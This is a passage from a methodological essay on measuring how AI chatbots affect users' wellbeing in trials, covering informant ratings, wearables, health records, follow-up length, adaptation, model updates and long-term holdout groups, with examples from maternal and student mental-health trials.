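The correlation of 0.42 between self-ratings and friends' ratings reflects errors in both. If a friend's rating is as accurate as the user's own and their errors are unrelated, each correlates with actual wellbeing at √0.42, or about 0.65. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (Zou, Schimmack and Gere, 2013) presents a model that uses several raters and measures to estimate how valid each one is. Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) combined self-reports with reports by others, in samples that included 20,886 Estonians, to study personality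 and life satisfaction without depending on one method.

These correlations mostly compare different people. A sister who knows that Ana is generally happier than Ben may not notice that Ana has improved slightly since March. Researchers therefore need evidence that friends and relatives notice changes over weeks, which could come from a trial of a treatment known to work.

A chatbot can also change how friends and family rate a user by changing what they hear from him. If a man now takes his complaints to the chatbot, his wife will hear fewer of them and may think he is happier. Asking her about things she can see, such as whether he laughs, goes out or keeps his plans, would help. Participants should name their raters before random assignment, and researchers should blind the raters as they would clinicians.

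### Wristbands and phones

A wristband records movement, from which software estimates sleep and activity. Users' politeness affects these estimates much less than it affects questionnaire answers, but the software can mistake lying still for sleeping, and more sleep doesn't always improve wellbeing. In the Indian trial, sleep aids and encouragement added 27 minutes of measured sleep a night, but the extra sleep did not detectably improve people's wellbeing. A chatbot that repeatedly reminds its users to go to bed could produce a similar result. Step counts have the same weakness if the chatbot recommends walks.

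Phones can record where people go, how often they call others and when they use the screen. These data show what someone did but rarely why. Someone who stays home for a week could be depressed or caring for a new baby. A statistical model that predicts mood from phone data in one group of students may also fail in older people with different routines, so researchers have to validate it in people like those in the trial.

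Screen time is an especially poor outcome for these studies, because using a chatbot adds to it whether or not the chatbot affects wellbeing. Time spent near other people's phones might be more useful for studying loneliness, although it would not distinguish time with friends from time on a crowded train.

### Health, work and study records

Health-care and prescription records are useful because they continue after participants stop answering surveys. They are well suited to rare, serious events such as emergency admissions, but are hard to interpret as measures of ordinary wellbeing. A new antidepressant prescription may mean that someone got worse, or that a chatbot persuaded her to seek help she had needed for years. Many distressed people never see a doctor, so their distress would not appear in these records.

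Work and study records are even less suitable when the product is a general assistant. A meta-analysis of 47 studies with 38,946 students found a correlation of only 0.16 between academic achievement and wellbeing. Even if all of that correlation arose because happier students get better grades, a chatbot that raised wellbeing by 0.1 SD would raise grades by only about 0.016 SD, and a trial would need roughly 58,000 students per group to detect it. If some of the correlation arose because good grades make students happier, the effect on grades would be smaller still.

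The larger problem with using grades to measure wellbeing is that an assistant can raise them by helping with essays. It can also raise sales figures or the number of reports completed at work by helping with those tasks. These gains may be worth having for their own sake, and an objective list theorist might count real learning as part of wellbeing, but they don't show that anyone feels better. Attendance is a slightly better measure than output because an assistant can't go to work in the user's place.

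### Cognitive tasks and stress hormones

It is hard to fake a high score on cognitive tasks like those in the Mexican trial, but these tasks measure attention, speed and effort rather than wellbeing. Practice and motivation also affect scores, and a participant grateful for a free app might try harder.

Cortisol, a stress hormone, seems more promising because people can't easily adjust it to please a researcher. But its level in saliva changes through the day and after exercise, so one sample isn't very informative. Hair samples reflect average cortisol over months, which is too long for a four-week trial, and these averages have generally shown little relation to how stressed people say they feel. Cortisol might support a claim about bodily stress in a long trial, but it can't show whether a user is less lonely or more satisfied with her life.

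### Product data and the user's own chats

Companies already have data on time spent, retention and ratings without running a survey. These data measure demand for the product, as willingness to pay does. A daily reminder or a better voice can raise them without changing wellbeing. The data can also miss a benefit that lasts after people stop using the product, as in Mexico. Angelucci and colleagues point out that a company paid by subscription may capture little of the value of a product that works in its first few weeks. Such a company has a commercial reason to prefer the version people keep using.

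A language model could estimate users' mood from every message they send a chatbot, a newer method that needs no surveys. But these estimates still rest on the user's word, and the treatment itself changes what users write. A chatbot that asks for three good things about the day will get more cheerful messages than one that invites people to talk about grief, and users may also pick up a chatbot's phrases. Even if the model scores every sentence correctly, the scores could differ between trial groups when wellbeing does not.

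People on a waiting list or in a group that has given up AI have no chats to score, so the researchers would have nothing to compare with the users' chats. They might be left with a before-and-after study of people who still use the product.

A safer method is to ask everyone in both groups to write for five minutes about the past two days, on a separate website. Researchers would remove any mention of the chatbot before a language model scored the texts, and people who didn't know which group each writer was in would score a sample by hand to check for errors. If the model's errors differed between the groups, its scores would be unusable. Even with these precautions, the texts would still be self-report and could contain demand effects.

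### When the measures disagree

Self-report should stay the main outcome in most trials, because people know things about their own lives that no record contains. Researchers can add vignettes to check how people use the scale, ratings from two friends or relatives, and one record that suits the product's claim. For a sleep app that record would be wristband data, and for a companion app it might be a log of time with other people. Researchers should report these measures separately.

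Before the trial, researchers should also write down how much they expect each measure to change if the claimed benefit is real. Suppose users report a gain of 0.3 SD, and earlier work suggests that friends would then report about 0.2 SD. If the friends' ratings show no change, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, the users' answers probably overstate the benefit. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the friends' ratings are weak evidence either way, and a flat result for grades or cortisol would be even weaker evidence.

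If users report no gain but their friends do, the users may have raised their standards, which the vignettes can help test, or they may be complaining less around their friends. If the AI system improves sleep or attendance but neither users nor their friends report a change, calling that a gain in wellbeing would need a separate argument.

Agreement between measures is more convincing when they have different weaknesses. A user who wants to be polite could misreport her bedtimes, missed workdays and mood in the same survey. But if she reports feeling better, a sister who doesn't know about the app sees her going out more, and a wristband shows her sleeping longer, politeness can't easily explain all three.

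## How long to follow users

An improvement in wellbeing that shows up in both friends' reports and wristband data in the second week may be gone by the tenth. The effects of an AI system also appear at different speeds, so the length of follow-up determines which ones a trial can detect.

| Follow-up | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Mood after a conversation | Whether the mood lasts until the next day |
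| Weeks | Early skills, and the appeal of something new | Whether people keep up the skills once the novelty wears off |
| Months | Habits, friendships, reliance on the system | Harm that builds up over years |
| A year or more | Lasting change, including skills that outlast use | Benefits that came and went before the survey |

A trial of chatbot conversations about vaccination shows that results can depend on when participants are surveyed. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports on 1,297 parents of children eligible for the HPV vaccine. Parents who talked to a chatbot were more willing to vaccinate than parents who got no message, both immediately and 15 days later, but not at 45 days. The conversations didn't increase reported vaccinations at either follow-up. A trial that stopped at 15 days would have missed that the effect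 on willingness faded, though willingness to vaccinate isn't a measure of wellbeing.

### Fading gains and delayed harm

People often get used to changes in their lives, and their mood drifts back towards its usual level. Psychologists call this adaptation. Suppose a chatbot raises wellbeing by 0.3 SD at first, and half of the remaining gain disappears every two months:

gain after t months = 0.3 × 0.5^(t ÷ 2)

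About 0.21 SD of the benefit would remain after one month and 0.005 SD after a year. A single survey at twelve months would find no benefit, even though users would have been 0.07 SD better off on average over the year. A hedonist would count those better months, so a long trial needs early surveys too.

Harm can also appear late. Suppose a companion chatbot raises wellbeing by 0.1 SD from the first day, but its users slowly lose touch with friends, which lowers their wellbeing by a further 0.02 SD each month. A six-week trial would show a benefit of 0.07 SD. After five months the benefit would be gone, and after a year users would be 0.14 SD worse off. The trial that compared Replika with word games lasted three weeks, too short to detect such a pattern.

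To find out whether a system teaches skills that outlast use, researchers have to keep surveying people after they stop using it. The gains in the Mexican trial lasted despite a steep fall in use, but those from a digital programme for pregnant women shrank over time. HealthDay's *Self-Led, Digital Intervention Lowers Anxiety During Pregnancy* (2026) describes a trial of the programme, RELAX, which consists of twelve 17-minute sessions over four weeks. The 268 participants were prone to repetitive negative thinking. At eight weeks, those given RELAX scored 5.5 points lower on a scale of perinatal anxiety than those given usual care, and 0.8 points lower on depression. At 36 weeks, the differences were 2.1 and 0.2 points, and neither was significant.

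These results don't prove that the benefits faded. The interval for perinatal anxiety at 36 weeks runs from 5.5 points better to 1.4 points worse, which includes the original effect. To show fading, researchers have to test the change in the effect between the two dates, which takes a larger sample than testing the effect at either date.

### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

A trial in JAMA Network Open followed people with access to a generative chatbot for a year and found no benefit for anxiety or depression. The researchers enrolled 400 people in 49 US states and the District of Columbia between October 2023 and December 2024 (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). All were pregnant or had a baby younger than six months, and all belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half access to a maternal health chatbot and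 the other half a children's book each month.

| Outcome at 12 months | Chatbot minus books | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 anxiety (0–21) | +0.10 | −0.77 to 0.96 |
| PHQ-9 depression (0–27) | −0.23 | −1.05 to 0.59 |

Sleep duration, emergency visits and postpartum check-ups did not differ significantly either.

The intervals exclude benefits as large as those in the Mexican trial at six months (1.0 point on anxiety and 1.5 points on a very similar depression scale), but not a benefit of 0.1 SD, which is roughly half a point on either scale. The Mexican trial admitted only women who were distressed. This trial does not seem to have had such a rule, and mothers who start with few symptoms have little room to improve.

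A trial registration on the website Syfrah (2023) matches this trial in size, control group and start date, so it probably describes the same study. The registration names Rosie, a University of Maryland chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infant health using sources such as children's hospitals and government agencies. If the trial tested Rosie, the null result is less surprising. A mother who learns that her baby's rash is harmless may sleep better that night, but this won't necessarily affect her depression score a year later.

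The registration lists depression, emergency visits and well-baby visits as primary outcomes. Yesil also presents anxiety as one, but this unregistered addition matters less because the anxiety result was not positive.

In a smaller trial of Rosie in Spanish, *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 women to Rosie or monthly children's books for three months. The median Rosie user asked 27 questions, although the researchers paid 50 cents for each health question. Women asked more in the early weeks than later. If mothers in the year-long trial followed the same pattern, the twelve-month survey came long after most of their use.

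Women who used Rosie in the Spanish trial rated their satisfaction with its answers at 4.5 out of 5. Their anxiety fell by 2.0 points (p = 0.02), but anxiety also fell by 1.5 points among women who got books, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Norell and colleagues chose the books partly to give both groups a sense of support. But the books don't match Rosie's interaction, personal answers or payments, so women probably expected more benefit from Rosie.

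In the year-long trial, people who used the chatbot more slept longer but were more anxious. Anxious mothers may have asked more questions, as Yesil points out, so this comparison is subject to self-selection.

Other trials with new mothers found benefits. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* reports large improvements over a waiting list at two and six weeks, in a trial with 184 women. That trial selected women with symptoms and gave them a form of therapy. Either of these differences, or the waiting-list comparison, could explain the result, so it doesn't show that chatbots help new mothers for six weeks and then stop helping.

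A trial that follows users for a year can still find a benefit. According to HealthDay's *Smartphone App Successfully Supports First-Time Moms* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 642 first-time mothers to usual care or to usual care plus Baby2Home, an app that includes support from a human care manager. Over the first year after birth, mothers with the app had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. This is a preliminary conference result, and the trial can't separate the effect of the app from that of the care manager.

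### Two years after a coached therapy app

A trial of a non-AI app is a useful benchmark for lasting benefits. Michelle Newman and colleagues screened 39,194 students at 26 US universities and randomly assigned 6,205 who had, or were at high risk of, depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. One group got an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy, with human coaches who gave feedback by text message. The other got a referral to campus services. According to the registration on Syfrah, this meant giving students information about making an appointment and encouraging them to make one. *Training, supervision, and experience of coaches offering digital guided self-help* reports that students already in treatment could not join.

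HealthDay's *Digital therapy app improves mental health of college students* (2026) gives the odds of having any mental disorder in the app group, relative to the referral group:

| Time since the start | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.80 |
| Six months | 0.77 |
| Two years | 0.82 |

An odds ratio below 1 means the app group had lower odds of a disorder than the referral group. If half of the referral group had a disorder at two years, an odds ratio of 0.82 would mean that about 45% of the app group had one. The difference is modest for any one student, but it hardly shrank over two years.

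Students may have learned skills and kept using them, or early help may have stopped mild problems from becoming severe. The app group was also more likely to get any help. Nearly 75% used the app at least once, while 30% of the referral group reported receiving treatment within six months, according to WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health*. These figures aren't quite comparable, since opening an app once takes much less effort than starting treatment. The trial supports offering the coached app instead of just a referral, but it doesn't show that an automated coach would do as well.

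Even a long trial needs a control group. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports on a year-long trial of a digital treatment for distressed breast cancer survivors. Anxiety and depression fell by 0.60 to 1.24 SD in both the treatment group and a control group that got educational material by smartphone. The treatment did better than the control on anxiety but not on depression.

### Keeping a comparison for a year

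A waiting list stops being a control group when its members get access to the product. The trials with mothers and students avoided this by giving the control group books or a referral, with no promise of the product later.

If researchers do want to promise everyone access, they can randomize when each person gets it. Suppose they randomly split 2,000 people into four equal groups, which get a chatbot now, in three months, in six months or in twelve. Just before the second group starts, researchers can compare 500 people who have the chatbot with 1,500 who don't. Just before the last group starts, they can still compare 500 people who have had it for a year with 500 who haven't had it yet. If nobody drops out, the margin of error grows only from about 0.10 SD in the first comparison to 0.12 SD in the second. Comparing the two middle groups at that point shows whether nine months of access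 does more than six. The main problem is keeping the last group interested while they wait a year.

If people in the control group gradually start using AI on their own, the difference between the groups shrinks, which can look like adaptation. Suppose 90% of the group with access use a chatbot, and use in the control group rises from 20% to 60% during the year. Even if each user gets a constant benefit of 0.2 SD, the difference between the groups would fall from 0.14 to 0.06 SD. Mothers who received books could have asked ChatGPT about their babies, so every survey should include questions about AI use.

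Dropout accumulates too. If 3% of participants leave each month, 69% remain after a year and 48% after two. It can help to ask three questions every fortnight, for example, and give the full questionnaires only a few times a year. The short surveys show when an effect appears and fades, and how people were doing shortly before they left.

Repeating a short survey during the year also improves precision. If six scores from the same person correlate at 0.6 with one another, averaging them helps about as much as recruiting 50% more people. But an average over the year can hide a benefit that turns into harm, so researchers should also report how the effect changes over time.

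### When the model changes during the trial

By the time a long trial ends, its chatbot may be out of date. According to its registration, the Rosie trial took 2.3 years from the first enrolment to the last visit, because people joined over many months and each was then followed for a year.

Researchers can keep the model unchanged by running an open one themselves. In the Spanish trial, Norell and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a university server. They still fixed translation problems, broken links and missing information in Rosie as participants reported them, so the product changed even though the model could stay the same. Freezing the whole product would have left known errors in a health tool for new mothers. A better plan is to allow safety fixes and record them.

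Researchers often can't prevent updates to a commercial chatbot during a trial, so they should record the date of every change to the model, its instructions or its features, and label each conversation with a version number. The trial then measures the effect of access to a changing product, which is what subscribers get.

A log of updates doesn't by itself show which version helped. If wellbeing improves in the eighth month, just after an update, the cause could be the new version or eight months of practice. Having people join at different times helps separate the two, because the same update then reaches some users in their eighth month and others in their third. Keeping a random half of users on the old version for another two months would be better still. The long trial would then include a comparison of versions, which researchers may be able to blind.

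### Long-term holdout groups

A developer can keep a long-term holdout group, a small random share of users who get a feature months or years after everyone else. With 10 million users, a 1% holdout contains 100,000 people. If 5% of them answer a wellbeing survey, and so do 5,000 randomly chosen users with the feature, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 0.04 SD, a precision few academic trials reach.

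Low response rates could easily bias the result, so the developer should choose the survey sample at the start and keep paying those people to answer even if they stop using the app. The developer should also ask for consent to long-term research and give the holdout group all safety fixes.

A developer could keep a random group of users on last year's product, adding only safety fixes, rather than withhold a single feature. If the developer spent the year choosing changes because they increased use, comparing this group with other users would show whether those changes together made users better or worse off.

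OpenAI's experiment with academics lasted four weeks and Meta's lasted six, and neither was a long-term holdout. Companies can run holdouts without publishing them, so published papers don't show how often developers have used them to study wellbeing.

### An old model for a year or a new one for a month?

A short trial of a current chatbot shows its early effect, while a long trial of an older one shows how an effect can change over time. Researchers could combine them:

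predicted later effect = early effect of the new chatbot × (later effect of the old one ÷ its early effect)

Suppose the old chatbot's benefit fell from 0.2 SD at six weeks to 0.1 SD at a year. If the new one's benefit is 0.3 SD at six weeks, its predicted benefit at a year is 0.15 SD.

The share of an early effect that remains seems to vary too much for the formula to work across different kinds of product. In the student trial, nearly 90% of the six-week effect remained at two years, measured by the logarithm of the odds ratio. For RELAX, the estimated effects on perinatal anxiety and depression at 36 weeks were only about 40% and 25% of those at eight weeks. The formula is more plausible for two versions of the same chatbot, though a new version that people find much harder to stop using could have a different long-term effect.

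The formula also fails if the old chatbot's early effect was close to zero, or if harm appeared only later. So a short trial of a new companion chatbot can't rule out that its users will slowly lose touch with their friends. A year-long trial of an older chatbot would be better evidence on that question, even if the chatbot's conversation now seems clumsy, because a year is long enough for friendships to change.

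For a therapy app that claims to reduce anxiety within a month, a short trial of the current version is a better choice than a long one. If the developer also claims that the benefit lasts, researchers can keep following the same participants and run a new short trial after each major update. If the newer version does about as well at six weeks as the older one did, the older version's one-year results become more relevant to people deciding whether to use the app now.
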